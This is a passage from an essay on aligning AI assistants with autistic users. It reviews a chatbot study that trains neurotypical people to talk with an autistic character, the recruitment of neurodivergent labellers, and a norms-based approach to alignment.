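Most communication training teaches autistic people to adapt. *NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that trains neurotypical people instead. The user plays someone who brings home Thai food on pizza night and has to talk to Alex, an autistic character played by GPT-4o-mini. A bar shows Alex's stress level, and when a message raises it, the system explains what Alex may be feeling and suggests what to say next.

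Thirty neurotypical adults took part, and half of them received coaching through the bar, explanations and suggestions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements such as one that most communication problems would disappear if autistic people followed typical social rules. Agreement fell by 0.63 points in the coached group and rose by 0.30 points in the uncoached group. The coached group finished in a median of 8 turns, compared with 11 for the uncoached group.

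Alex was no less stressed at the end of the coached conversations, so the shorter conversations are the only sign that the coaching helped the exchange itself. The stress score is also partly circular, because it falls when the user validates Alex's feelings or offers options, which is what the coach recommends. Two human raters agreed closely with the stress scores for 15 scripted conversations, but Tang and colleagues do not say whether either rater was autistic.

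Alex runs on the same model that Park and colleagues used for their simulated students, so people who practise with Alex may learn to handle the model's stereotype of a dependent autistic person. This is a further reason to doubt that what they learn would help them with a real person. Tang and colleagues tested one scenario, measured only immediate effects, and say that future work needs autistic collaborators.

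Coaching labellers could improve a preference-learning system indirectly, by improving its data. Labellers who rate videos of autistic people, for example, could learn not to treat a lack of eye contact as a sign of boredom. Developers would have to check the labellers' ratings against what the people in the videos reported feeling, since coaching could replace one wrong interpretation with another.

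### Recruiting neurodivergent labellers and test authors

Adding labellers from a minority can change a close result. In the earlier example, the softened answer won narrowly even though 15 per cent of labellers strongly preferred the blunt one. If their share rose above about 18 per cent, the blunt answer would win.

Everyone would then get blunt answers, including the large majority who slightly prefer softened ones. With only one reward model, recruitment changes which users get answers they don't like. Recruitment should achieve more when combined with a method like LoRe, because labellers who dislike heavy formatting provide the data to learn a score for it. Users who share that preference could then benefit, whatever their neurotype.

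The case for giving neurodivergent labellers extra influence is stronger when the question is about harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most labellers don't notice a form of discrimination, a system trained on their pooled judgements will probably cause harm. They suggest choosing labellers from the people most affected by the harm, who also tend to know more about it. In serious disagreements, developers might even follow the person who objects most strongly. This approach makes sense for deciding whether a joke demeans autistic people, but much less sense for deciding how long an answer should be, where nobody has special knowledge of what others like.

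Neurodivergent test authors could write characters who mean exactly what they say, which would expose models that treat every remark as a hint. But a single autistic author would reflect only one person's way of communicating. Recruiting many would help, though written tests and labelling work would still leave out most people who use few words.

### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, using preferences as evidence about those norms and about the people it serves. On this view, a good general-purpose assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, does not assume that a preference in one setting applies in another, leaves hard choices to the person and respects other people's interests.

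An assistant like this would not conclude that a guest likes parties just because she goes to them when her friends would disapprove if she didn't. If a tired autistic user asked whether to join her colleagues for drinks, the assistant would help her think about what she wanted from the evening, without choosing for her based on her diagnosis.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train models on judgements about a standard, though they don't describe it that way. Labellers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it is what they would want as users. Groups that understand "helpful" differently could discuss what the standard should be.

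Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that, under their proposal, an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, so it could still misread an autistic user's behaviour. It might do less damage, because it would be less sure of its conclusions.

The norms themselves could also favour one neurotype. Many people think a good assistant should notice what they mean without being told, but someone who says exactly what she means may want it to take her words literally. As a compromise, the assistant could ask whenever two interpretations would lead to different help, but some users find frequent questions overwhelming, which is why ATTUNE has a setting for pace. People might agree more easily on letting users control such things than on one way of doing them.

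Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the norms, and they favour standards that nobody could reasonably reject. Where real negotiation is impractical, they suggest using norms that people *would* agree to. This requires predicting what autistic people would accept, and non-autistic designers who try may misunderstand them in the way Milton described. Including autistic people in the negotiation would avoid this, provided they can take part in a way that suits them, since a fast group discussion would exclude some and a written consultation would exclude others.
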